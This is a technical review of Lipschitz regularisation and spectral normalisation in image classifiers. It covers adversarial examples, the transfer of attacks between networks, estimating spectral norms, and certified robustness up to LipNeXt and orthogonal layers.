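# Lipschitz regularisation and spectral normalisation in neural networks: effects on adversarial robustness and on the transfer of attacks

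## What a Lipschitz constant is, and how adversarial attacks transfer

Lipschitz regularisation is a family of training methods that limit how much a neural network's output can change when its input changes. Spectral normalisation, the most common of these methods, rescales the weights of every layer during training so that no layer can amplify a change in its input by more than a chosen factor. Researchers use these methods to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. An attacker who cannot inspect a network can train a different one, make adversarial examples for it, and try them on the original. In several experiments, this worked more often when the attacker's own network was smoother.

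### Adversarial examples and what the attacker can see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible change that worked for every image on every network they tried.

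Most later work fixes the size of the change in advance. The attacker may add to an image any perturbation whose length is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Which perturbations this allows depends on the norm used to measure length. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values per image, and a common L-infinity budget there is 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 makes a change with an L2 length of about 1.74. A guarantee against all L2 changes of up to 0.5 would therefore not cover most of the perturbations available to this attacker. This mismatch is common because Lipschitz bounds usually use L2 and attacks often use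 L-infinity.

In a white-box attack the attacker has the network's weights and can compute the gradient of its loss (the quantity that training makes small) with respect to the input. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, moves the input a small step in a direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the allowed region, PGD moves the input back to the nearest point inside it. The attacker repeats this for a fixed number of steps, often from several random starting points. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), used for L-infinity budgets, takes a single step that changes every input value by ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.

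Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image and ended at nearly the same loss each time. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also trained networks on the examples PGD produced, which is called adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of images correctly against a strong white-box attack and more than 64% against weaker attacks by someone without access to the network. Robust accuracy, the accuracy that remains under attack, is always measured against a particular attack, and a stronger one may lower it.

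In a query-based attack, the attacker doesn't have the network's weights but can send it a limited number of inputs and observe the outputs. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the probabilities the network returns, from decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label. According to *RobustBlack* (2024), query-based attacks generally succeed more often than transfer attacks.

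A transfer attack needs no answers from the target model. The attacker makes adversarial examples on a substitute model that they own, often called a surrogate, and then submits them to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) adopts a strict version, in which the attacker sends the target no queries while making the examples. The transfer rate is the share of these examples that the target misclassifies, though papers differ in which examples they count.

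Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer rates on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They split its 60,000 training images into two halves and trained a small network on each. Perturbations just large enough to fool the first network fooled the second on only 5.9% of images. Enlarging the same perturbations from a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, raised the rate to 43%. Random noise of that size caused errors on 2.7% of images. The perturbations therefore transfer between networks that share no training images, at a rate that depends heavily on perturbation size.

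### The Lipschitz constant and the product bound

Let f be the function that turns an input into the network's class scores. Its Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. Both lengths are L2 lengths here, as in most of the literature. If L is 10, a change of length 0.1 in the input moves the scores by at most 1. Restricting x and y to a small region gives a local Lipschitz constant, which can be much smaller than the global one.

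A known L is useful for defence because, together with the margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest other score), it gives a distance within which the predicted label cannot change. L alone does not determine this distance, since dividing all the scores by 100 divides both L and the margin by 100 without changing any decision.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer, which computes Wx + b, is the largest singular value of the matrix W, also called its spectral norm. The bias b cancels when one subtracts two outputs, leaving W(x − y), and the largest singular value is the most that W can lengthen a vector. W lengthens a vector along the corresponding singular direction by exactly that factor, so no smaller constant will do. The activation functions between linear layers have their own constants. The usual one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a constant of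 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a constant of 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so a bound for a GELU network needs a small upward correction.

A network applies its layers in sequence, and each can stretch what the previous one has already stretched, so the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on L. Szegedy and colleagues computed the spectral norms for AlexNet, an early image classifier with eight layers of weights, and found values between 2.75 and 11, whose product is about 790,000. As they noted, a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough bound rules them out.

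A two-layer example shows how loose the product can be. Let the first weight matrix be W₁ = diag(3, 0.5), which triples the first coordinate and halves the second. Apply ReLU, and then let the second matrix be W₂ = diag(0.5, 3), which does the reverse. Each matrix has spectral norm 3, so the product bound is 9. But the network computes

f(x₁, x₂) = (1.5 · max(0, x₁), 1.5 · max(0, x₂)),

and its true constant is 1.5. The bound would be right only if the direction that the first layer stretches most were also the direction that the second layer stretches most.

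In this example, spectral normalisation divides each matrix by its spectral norm, so that each has norm 1. The product bound falls from 9 to 1 and the true constant from 1.5 to 1/6, which makes the network six times flatter than the constraint requires. Orthogonal layers avoid this particular problem because their singular values all equal 1, so they don't shrink the input in any direction.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured the gap between the product bound and the true constant. They trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer on two-dimensional data, where a grid search comes close to the true constant. For four layers, the product bound was 33 and the grid search gave 6.6. For ten layers, the bound was 19,248 and the grid search gave 17. They attribute the gap to the misalignment in the example above. If the leading singular directions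 of neighbouring layers were random and dominated the other directions, each activation layer would cut the true constant by a factor of about π. A refined bound that treats the layers in pairs gave 2,463 for the ten-layer network, still more than a hundred times the grid-search value.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for all such networks unless P = NP. Jordan (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that for the L1 and L-infinity norms it is hard even to approximate the constant within a factor that grows almost linearly with the input dimension. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) showed that for three-layer networks, approximation within any fixed factor is NP-hard. These are worst-case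 results, and particular networks can be easier. The convex-programming method in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gave bounds that almost coincided with the true constant on networks trained for MNIST. For large image classifiers, though, the "Lipschitz constant" reported in a paper is nearly always an upper bound or a sampled estimate.

Residual blocks and attention layers complicate the product further. A residual block adds its input to the output of a small subnetwork, so its constant can be as large as 1 plus the subnetwork's. Eight such blocks, each with a subnetwork normalised to 1, have a combined bound of 2⁸ = 256, so normalising every layer does not guarantee that the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. Standard dot-product attention, the core of transformers, has no finite global constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in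 *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace this to the layer multiplying the input by itself, which lets the layer's sensitivity grow without limit as the input grows.

### Three quantities that papers call smoothness

The Lipschitz constant is the steepest rate of change in the scores over all possible inputs. Many papers use "smooth" to describe models trained to control a different quantity. Some training methods reduce the size of the loss gradient at the data points, which measures how fast the loss rises when an attacker begins to move away from a real image. Others reduce the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly that gradient changes as the input moves.

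To measure curvature, one collects the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input values in a matrix, the Hessian, and takes its largest eigenvalue ν. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out what ν does to an attack. They assumed that near an image the loss is roughly quadratic, with a gradient of length g, and that the loss has to rise by c before the label changes. The smallest successful perturbation then has an L2 length of at least

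(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With g = c = 1, this length is close to 1 when ν is close to 0, and drops to 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.33 at ν = 12. When the loss curves upward, the attacker reaches the threshold at a shorter length than if the loss kept its initial slope.

The scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their exact second derivative is zero almost everywhere, however steep the network is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compared the loss gradients at two points a small but finite distance apart, and built a training penalty, CURE, from the difference. On CIFAR-10, against 20-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 (a residual network with 18 layers) kept 36.3% accuracy after training with CURE, compared with 0.0% after normal training and 43.7% after adversarial training. CURE also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.9% to 81.2%. The paper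 describes CURE as on par with adversarial training, which is generous given the seven-point gap, but penalising curvature clearly produced much of the robustness.

The usual ways of controlling each quantity are as follows.

| Quantity | Usual control | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant of the network | Spectral normalisation or orthogonal layers | How far the true constant lies below the bound; the margin |
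| Size of the loss gradient at the data | Input-gradient or Jacobian penalties | Steepness away from the training points |
| Curvature of the loss | Curvature penalties | Steepness of a loss that is nearly straight |

An input-gradient penalty adds the size of the loss gradient at each training image to the training loss. A Jacobian penalty does the same with the derivatives of the class scores. Penalties reduce a quantity without guaranteeing how small it becomes, whereas exact layer constraints give a bound that holds for every input. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) links the curvature of the activation function to that of the whole network, so replacing the activation is another way to change ν.

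A function of one variable shows how far the three quantities can come apart. Take an input x that belongs to the correct class when it is positive, and let the loss be

ℓ(x) = a · log(1 + e^(−kx)).

The number k sets how sharply the loss bends near the decision boundary at x = 0, and a scales the whole curve. The Lipschitz constant of this loss is its steepest slope, ak, and its greatest curvature is ak²/4. At a data point x = 1, the slope has size ak/(1 + e^k).

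| a | k | Lipschitz constant | Slope at x = 1 | Greatest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.0005 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | practically 0 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 4.75 | 0.25 |

A function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can have a curvature of 0.25 or 25, and so can one with a constant of 10. The loss can have a tiny slope at the data point and still be steep and sharply curved nearby, as the row with a = 1 and k = 10 shows. The only implication that holds is that a small Lipschitz constant forces a small gradient everywhere, because no slope can exceed the constant. For a real classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss gradient is at most √2 times the Lipschitz constant of the scores.

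In all four rows, the boundary stays at x = 0 and the nearest misclassified input stays at distance 1 from the data point. The rows differ in how easily a gradient-based attack finds that input. Where the slope is practically zero, PGD has almost no gradient to follow and may fail, even though the adversarial example is just as close. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can therefore give a false impression of robustness. A low transfer rate from such a model is similarly ambiguous, because a substitute with no usable gradient is poorly suited to crafting attacks.

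### Why protection and transfer might go together

When a network's loss has low curvature, a single-step attack can find almost as many errors as a many-step one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 38.0% accuracy against the single step of FGSM and 0.2% against twenty steps of PGD. After they fine-tuned it on adversarial examples, which sharply lowered the curvature, it kept 61.0% and 56.9%. With curvature this low, the gradient keeps roughly the same direction across the whole budget. It seems plausible that this direction depends less on features specific to one network and more on what several networks have in common, but the experiment didn't test this, because each attack was computed on the same network it was tested against.

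The first table of transfer rates, from Szegedy and colleagues, provides similar weak evidence. Their MNIST models included three linear classifiers that differed only in the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that also tends to lower the spectral norm. Perturbations made on the classifier with the weakest penalty fooled a network with two hidden layers on 2% of images, while those made on the classifier with the strongest penalty fooled it on 48.1%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the heavily penalised classifier was harder to fool and needed larger perturbations, averaging 0.14 per pixel against 0.062. But size alone does not explain the higher rate, since random noise of 0.3 per pixel fooled the network on only 5% of images.

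Separating the effect of the budget from that of the substitute's smoothness requires experiments that hold the budget fixed and vary the smoothness. These experiments must also account for the target model, because transfer depends on how closely its loss gradients agree with the substitute's. The smoothness that protects a model from attack might also make it a better tool for attacking other models.

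## Spectral normalisation added to adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that penalising the spectral norms of a network's layers might make it harder to fool, but they did not test the idea. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, turned it into a training method. They kept the rows of each weight matrix nearly orthonormal (perpendicular to one another and of length 1), which holds all its singular values near 1. After every training step they replaced W with

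(1 + η)W − ηWWᵀW,

where η is a small number. This changes a singular value s by ηs(1 − s²), so values below 1 rise and values above 1 fall. In residual blocks they took a weighted average of the two branches instead of their sum, so the product bound no longer doubles with every block.

Cisse and colleagues tested a Parseval network and an ordinary network of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using single-step FGSM attacks. When the perturbations had about 1/100 of the image's norm, the Parseval network kept 81.8% accuracy and the ordinary one 76.6%. At about 1/45 of the norm, the figures were 69.1% and 67.2%. When they also trained both networks on single-step adversarial examples, the Parseval network's advantage nearly vanished. It scored 86.9% against 86.8% on the smaller perturbations, and 84.5% against 84.9% on the larger ones. It was unclear from these numbers whether adding a Lipschitz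 constraint to adversarial training improved robustness.

Two other papers supplied the method that later work used, and neither was mainly about attacks. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary test images. They added a Lipschitz penalty to the training loss, proportional to the sum of the squared spectral norms. Weight decay shrinks every singular value of a matrix, but this penalty acts only on the largest, so the layer can still pass on information in other directions. For a VGG network (a plain convolutional design) trained on CIFAR-10 in batches of 4,096 images, the penalty raised test accuracy from 85.8% to 88.5%, compared with 86.3% for weight decay.

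Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, replaced the penalty with a rescaling that sets each layer's spectral norm to 1. In a generative adversarial network, one network, the generator, produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. "Adversarial" refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples. If the discriminator separates real from generated images perfectly, its gradient vanishes and the generator has nothing to learn from. Limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant helps prevent this.

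*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) added spectral normalisation to adversarial training because adversarially trained networks resist attacks on their training images far better than attacks on new ones. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks classified 99% of attacked training images correctly but only 50% of attacked test images.

### Estimating and capping the spectral norm

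Computing every singular value of every weight matrix at each training step would be slow. Power iteration estimates only the largest, and it needs only multiplications by W and by its transpose Wᵀ. It starts from a random vector u and repeats two steps:

v = Wu / ‖Wu‖, then u = Wᵀv / ‖Wᵀv‖.

Each round of power iteration increases the component of u along the leading singular direction relative to its other components. The estimate of the spectral norm is σ = vᵀWu.

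The matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values √45 ≈ 6.708 and √5 ≈ 2.236. Starting from u = (1, 0), Wu = (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). Then Wᵀv = (5, 4), which has length √41, so the estimate of the largest singular value is 6.403. The second round starts from the new u, (0.781, 0.625).

| Round | v | u | Estimate of the spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.600, 0.800) | (0.781, 0.625) | 6.403 |
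| 2 | (0.351, 0.936) | (0.716, 0.698) | 6.704 |

Two rounds bring the estimate within 0.1% of the true value. In this example each round cuts the unwanted part of u by a factor of 9, which is the squared ratio of the two singular values. Convergence is slower when the leading singular values are close together.

Farnia and colleagues run only one round per training step. They can do so because the weights change little between steps, so they keep the old u and continue from it. They then use the weights

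W / max(1, σ/β),

where β is the largest spectral norm they allow. With β = 1.6, the example matrix shrinks by a factor of 4.19 and its true norm becomes 1.601. The small excess arises because power iteration can underestimate the norm but never overestimates it. The other singular value falls to 0.53, whereas the Parseval correction would gradually bring both to 1.

A matrix whose norm is already below β stays unchanged. This rule is looser than that of Miyato and colleagues, which scales small matrices up to the target norm and large ones down to it. Farnia and colleagues found that classifiers trained faster with the looser rule.

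### Convolutions and batch normalisation

A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Yoshida and Miyato flattened the kernel into a matrix and computed the matrix's spectral norm, as did Miyato and colleagues. But this matrix describes what the layer does to one patch of the image. Neighbouring patches overlap, so a change in one pixel affects several outputs, and the whole layer can amplify the change by more than the matrix's spectral norm.

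For example, a one-dimensional kernel with three weights of 1/√3 has spectral norm 1 as a 1 × 3 matrix. Applied along a long row of equal values c, it outputs √3 · c at every position away from the ends, so the layer increases the norm of this input by a factor of nearly √3. Cisse and colleagues showed that, for a kernel of width 2k + 1, the layer's true norm is at most √(2k + 1) times the norm of the flattened kernel. For a 5 × 5 kernel on an image, the corresponding factor is 5. They divided the layer's output by this factor, which is always safe but often shrinks the output more than necessary. The kernel (0, 1, 0), for instance, only copies its input, but its output would still be divided by √3.

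The true norm also depends on the stride (how far the kernel moves between outputs) and the padding (the values placed around the border). Miyato and colleagues mentioned this in a footnote and treated it as a fixed factor. Farnia and colleagues instead computed the norm of the full operation. Convolution is linear, so it is equivalent to multiplying by a large matrix W. For a layer that turns a 32 × 32 colour image into 64 channels of the same size, W has about 200 million entries, although a 5 × 5 kernel has only 4,800 weights. Power iteration does not require constructing this matrix, because convolution computes Wu and transposed convolution, which deep learning libraries already include, computes Wᵀv. Running both with the layer's stride and padding yields the norm of the layer as the network uses it.

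The correction is large in practice. In an AlexNet with two convolutional layers and a target of 1.60, flattening the kernels left true norms of 7.72 and 7.45, while the full computation gave 1.60 for both. Accuracy on attacked validation images was 55% with flattened kernels and 60% with the full computation. However, Farnia and colleagues had tuned the target for their own method, and a lower target might have helped the flattened version. The comparison therefore does not show whether flattening is a worse regulariser once tuned. Papers that report "spectral normalisation" of a convolutional network with the same target may have imposed quite different constraints, depending on how they computed the norm.

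Batch normalisation can undo the bound even when every norm is correct. It subtracts each channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and multiplies by a learned gain. After training, the mean and standard deviation are fixed, so the layer is linear apart from a constant shift, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of gain to standard deviation across channels. If spectral normalisation has shrunk a layer's outputs to a standard deviation of 0.1, batch normalisation with a gain of 1 multiplies them by 10 and restores the sensitivity that the constraint removed. A valid product bound must therefore include the Lipschitz constant of each batch normalisation layer. Farnia and colleagues left batch normalisation out of their main experiments, along with weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training).

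### The generalisation bound

Farnia and colleagues proved an upper limit on a network's error rate on attacked test inputs. The limit is the sum of two terms. One is the share of attacked training inputs for which the margin is no more than a chosen value γ. The other grows with the complexity of the network and shrinks as the number of training examples n increases. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a smaller additive part, it is

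(B + ε) · d · √(hΦ/n) / γ.

Here B is the greatest length an input can have, ε the L2 budget of the attack, d the number of layers and h the number of units in each. The spectral norms enter through Φ. Write s₁, …, s_d for the layers' spectral norms and P for their product. Without an attack, Φ is P² multiplied by a sum over layers that measures how evenly each layer spreads its weight across its singular directions. With a single-step attack, Φ grows by a further factor of

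(1 + εC/κ)², where C = P · (s₁ + s₁s₂ + … + s₁s₂⋯s_d),

and κ is the smallest length that the loss gradient may have.

C rises very quickly with the norms. For a network with five layers, C is about 88,000 if each layer has a norm of 3, 265 if each norm is 1.6, and 5 if each is 1. The complexity term can grow geometrically with the number of attack steps unless C is small enough relative to κ and the step size.

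C is also an upper bound on how fast the loss gradient changes, and therefore on the curvature of the loss. Capping the layers' spectral norms thus limits curvature as well as steepness if the activation function is smooth. The proof covers activations such as tanh and ELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, but not ReLU itself. In Farnia and colleagues' experiments, ELU and ReLU networks generalised similarly.

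Each version of the theorem applies to one specified attack, so it does not rule out errors under a better attack, whereas a certificate would. Small spectral norms alone do not lower the bound, because the margin shrinks with them. The network must also still separate the attacked training images well for its size. Farnia and colleagues checked this on AlexNet and found that normalisation tightened the bound by a factor of about 100 after ordinary training and about 100,000 after adversarial training. Since the formula leaves its constants unspecified, these factors can be used to compare networks but not to predict an error rate.

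### Results with and without normalisation

The experiments covered 42 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method. The datasets were CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The architectures ranged from networks with one hidden layer to AlexNet, Inception and ResNet. Farnia and colleagues trained each network either normally or on examples from one of three attacks. The attacks were a single gradient step (FGSM when the budget is L-infinity), 15-step PGD, and WRM, which penalises the squared length of the perturbation instead of capping it. They tried four to six values of β for each combination and chose between them using 500 validation images.

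The L2 budget was 5% of the average length of an image, which came to 2.44 on CIFAR-10. That percentage is more than twice the largest in the Parseval results above. The figure of 2.44 is not directly comparable with budgets on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1. It implies an average image length of about 49, which is implausibly high on that scale, where a completely white image has a length of 55, so the pixel values had probably been standardised. If so, 2.44 corresponds to roughly 0.6 on the usual scale.

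The table gives selected results, in per cent. Each network was tested against the same attack used in its training, and each cell shows the figure without normalisation and then with it.

| Network and dataset | Attack | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | None | 100 → 100 | 79 → 79 | 21 → 21 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | One step, L2 | 98 → 93 | 54 → 63 | 44 → 30 |
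| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 15 steps, L2 | 99 → 92 | 50 → 62 | 49 → 30 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 15 steps, L-infinity | 99 → 86 | 44 → 54 | 55 → 32 |
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 15 steps, L2 | 99 → 100 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 42 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 15 steps, L2 | 99 → 100 | 49 → 55 | 50 → 45 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 15 steps, L-infinity | 98 → 72 | 44 → 53 | 54 → 19 |
| AlexNet, SVHN | 15 steps, L2 | 100 → 85 | 78 → 81 | 22 → 4 |
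| ELU network, MNIST | 15 steps, L2 | 99 → 100 | 97 → 97 | 2 → 3 |

Test accuracy rose in 31 of the 42 combinations and stayed the same to two decimal places in the other 11. The lack of any fall is weaker evidence for normalisation than it seems, because the options for β included no normalisation, which did best on the validation images in three cases. The gains are largest on CIFAR-10, where the gap was widest, and small on MNIST, where most networks had little room to improve. Each result is a single figure with no spread across repeated runs, so a difference of a point or two could be due to chance, though this is less likely for the gains of around ten points on several architectures.

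The gap between training and test accuracy is a poor measure of the benefit on its own, because a defender needs high accuracy on attacked test images. For the ResNet under the L-infinity attack, the gap shrank by 35 points, but 26 of those came from lower training accuracy and only 9 from higher test accuracy. The table omits the adversarially trained networks' accuracy on unaltered images, so readers cannot tell whether normalisation reduced it.

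### Regularisation or robustness

These results support the claim that spectral normalisation helps what a network learns from adversarial training carry over to new images. In a further experiment consistent with this, Farnia and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. AlexNet memorised them even under adversarial training. Normalisation made this much harder, while accuracy on correctly labelled test images stayed the same or improved.

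Other regularisers produced part of the same gain. For AlexNet trained on 15-step L2 attacks, Farnia and colleagues compared accuracy on attacked validation images:

| Regulariser | Attacked training images | Attacked validation images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 48% |
| Dropout | 99% | 52% |
| Batch normalisation | 100% | 54% |
| Weight decay | 84% | 55% |
| Spectral normalisation | 92% | 60% |

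Weight decay alone recovered 7 of the 12 points. Farnia and colleagues report only one setting each for weight decay and dropout but tuned β over several values, so some of the remaining 5 points may come from the tuning. The main experiments also compared spectral normalisation with no regularisation, which exaggerates its benefit to someone who already uses weight decay.

Spectral normalisation alone made AlexNet more robust to all three attacks than ordinary training did, but less robust than adversarial training did. Combining normalisation with adversarial training worked best. This ordering is unsurprising because the constraint was loose. Five layers, each with a norm of 1.6, have a product bound of about 10.5, so a perturbation of length 2.44 could move the scores by up to about 26. Constraints tight enough to certify predictions need different layers and different training.

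Spectral normalisation added little time where adversarial training was already slow. It lengthened 15-step adversarial training of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 by 5%, from 2,917 to 3,077 seconds, but lengthened ordinary training of the ResNet by 73%.

### Later variants and the strength of the attacks

The attacks of Farnia and colleagues were reasonable for 2018. Fifteen steps of 2ε/15 each can add up to twice the allowed perturbation, and because both gradient attacks rescale every step to a fixed length, smaller gradients alone do not weaken them. The loss gradients of the normalised AlexNet were also not close to zero at the training images. This makes it less likely that normalisation only hid the gradient, but does not rule it out, since all three attacks follow gradients and could fail for the same reason.

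*Fast Approximate Spectral Normalization for Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Pan and Mishra, 2021) uses a Lipschitz penalty like that of Yoshida and Miyato, despite its title, but estimates each layer's norm faster. Pan and Mishra approximate a two-dimensional kernel by a column and a row applied in turn, then compute the norm with a Fourier transform. For a VGG network on German traffic signs, an epoch took 18.1 seconds, compared with 29.1 for the power-iteration penalty and 14.5 without any penalty. Their method therefore took 38% less time than power iteration, and the 60.5% they report is the increase in speed.

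Pan and Mishra did not use adversarial training, and their robustness figures are hard to believe. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.1, accuracy on traffic signs was 61.0% without a penalty, 88.3% with the older penalty and 92.9% with theirs. Part of this gap was already there on unaltered images, where the three networks scored 83.5%, 91.7% and 95.5%. Under DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, the figures were 40.1%, 69.3% and 88.9%. DeepFool has no fixed budget in its standard form, so a successful run leaves almost no image correctly classified, whatever the network. Since the undefended network kept 40% accuracy, the attack probably often stopped before crossing the decision boundary, or the experiment limited it in some other way. Pan and Mishra also used two other attacks, one that minimises the L2 length of the change and one that alters a few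 influential pixels, but not PGD.

Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, instead penalised the spectral norm of the whole network's Jacobian (the derivatives of its scores) at each training image. This norm is the local steepness itself, not an upper bound on it. They estimated it by running power iteration through the network and back, with each ReLU fixed in the state it had for that image. During training, batch normalisation makes the scores for one image depend on the others in its batch, so they held the batch's mean and variance constant while computing the penalty.

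Penalising the exact norm gave better ordinary accuracy than penalising the layer norms, with 96.6% against 95.7% on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and 90.2% against 89.4% on CIFAR-10. Johansson and colleagues tested the robustness of small networks on KMNIST and on pictures of clothing, with an L-infinity budget of 32/255 and no adversarial training. They attacked the networks with PGD, with a variant of PGD that maximises the change in the predicted probabilities, and with Square, which queries the network and needs no gradients. The exact penalty gave the most robustness to both gradient attacks on KMNIST, but no method was best on every dataset and attack.

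They also measured the distance from each image to the nearest change of label in randomly sampled directions. On KMNIST these distances were similar for all the regularisers, although their accuracies under attack differed, and weight decay gave large distances but poor robustness. A random direction is rarely the one an attacker would choose, so an image can be far from a change of label in the sampled directions and still have an adversarial example close by.

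Since 2020, researchers have usually checked such results with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks by Croce and Hein that includes Square and two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes. It appeared too late for Cisse and colleagues and Farnia and colleagues to use. Pan and Mishra did not use it, and Johansson and colleagues ran Square on its own. The 62% for the normalised AlexNet is therefore its accuracy against one 15-step attack from 2018, and a stronger attack would probably lower it. The gain of about 12 points over the same network without normalisation could survive a stronger attack, since both networks would lose accuracy, but only if the normalised network did not lose more.

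## Certified robustness from Lipschitz bounds, up to LipNeXt

A certificate is a distance, computed for a single input, within which no perturbation can change the predicted label. It covers every attack within that distance, whereas the accuracies in the previous section hold only for the attacks used to measure them. Anyone who knows a network's Lipschitz constant can compute this distance from one forward pass. It is hard to build a network that has a small known constant and still separates the classes by a wide margin. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built such networks with up to two billion parameters and reported higher certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz-based networks on four standard image datasets.

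### The margin certificate

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, L its Lipschitz constant, and m the margin of an input that the network assigns to class y. For a perturbation δ to change the label to some other class j, the gap between F_y and F_j must shrink from at least m to zero. When the score vector moves by a distance d, the gap shrinks by at most √2 · d. The worst case is a move that lowers F_y by d/√2 and raises F_j by the same amount. Since δ moves the score vector by at most L‖δ‖, the label cannot change as long as

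‖δ‖ < m / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama built a training method around it in 2018, which they called Lipschitz-margin training.

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.72, the radius is about 0.51. With pixel values between 0 and 1, most papers test at L2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. For L = 1, these radii require margins of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, so this image is certified at all three.

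Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises the margin to 7.2 and L to 10, so the radius stays at 0.51. *LiST* (2026) makes the same point about temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant to adjust the network's confidence. A small L therefore protects an input only if the margin is large relative to it. For example, Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of 0.24.

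For the spectrally normalised AlexNet of Farnia and colleagues, the product bound of 10.5 would require a margin above 36 to certify an image at their attack budget of 2.44. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses a somewhat sharper certificate with a separate constant for each pair of classes. If the last layer computes two class scores with weight vectors w_y and w_j, the difference between the scores changes by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ times the change in the layer's input. This factor can be much less than √2 times the layer's spectral norm when the two vectors are similar.

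A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. Certified accuracy at a radius ε therefore counts only the test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε.

### Layers with a constant of exactly 1

Spectral normalisation can make a network's Lipschitz constant much smaller than its product bound of 1, as in the earlier two-layer example, and the gap grows with depth. Scaled to a spectral norm of 1, the example matrix from the previous section has singular values of 1 and 1/3. A change that lies along the weaker direction in each of ten such layers shrinks by a factor of about 59,000. The margins shrink too, but the certificate still uses L = 1, so the certified radius is needlessly small.

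A square orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, and so does any product of such matrices. The product bound is therefore exact for a stack of these layers without activations. Luo and colleagues also prove that a rectangular matrix with orthonormal rows or columns has a Lipschitz constant of 1. But if it has fewer outputs than inputs, it maps some directions to zero.

The Parseval networks of Cisse and colleagues only pulled the weights towards orthogonality, which kept their Lipschitz constants close to 1 but did not guarantee a bound. Later layers guarantee the bound by construction. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns it into a weight matrix whose singular values are at most 1. BCOP (2019) builds convolution kernels from small orthogonal matrices. SOC, by Singla and Feizi (2021), forms A = θ − θᵀ and takes the matrix exponential exp(A),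 which is always orthogonal because Aᵀ = −A. In two dimensions, A contains a single free number a, and exp(A) is a rotation by an angle of a radians. Trockman and Kolter (2021) obtained an orthogonal matrix from the same A with the Cayley transform, (I − A)⁻¹(I + A).

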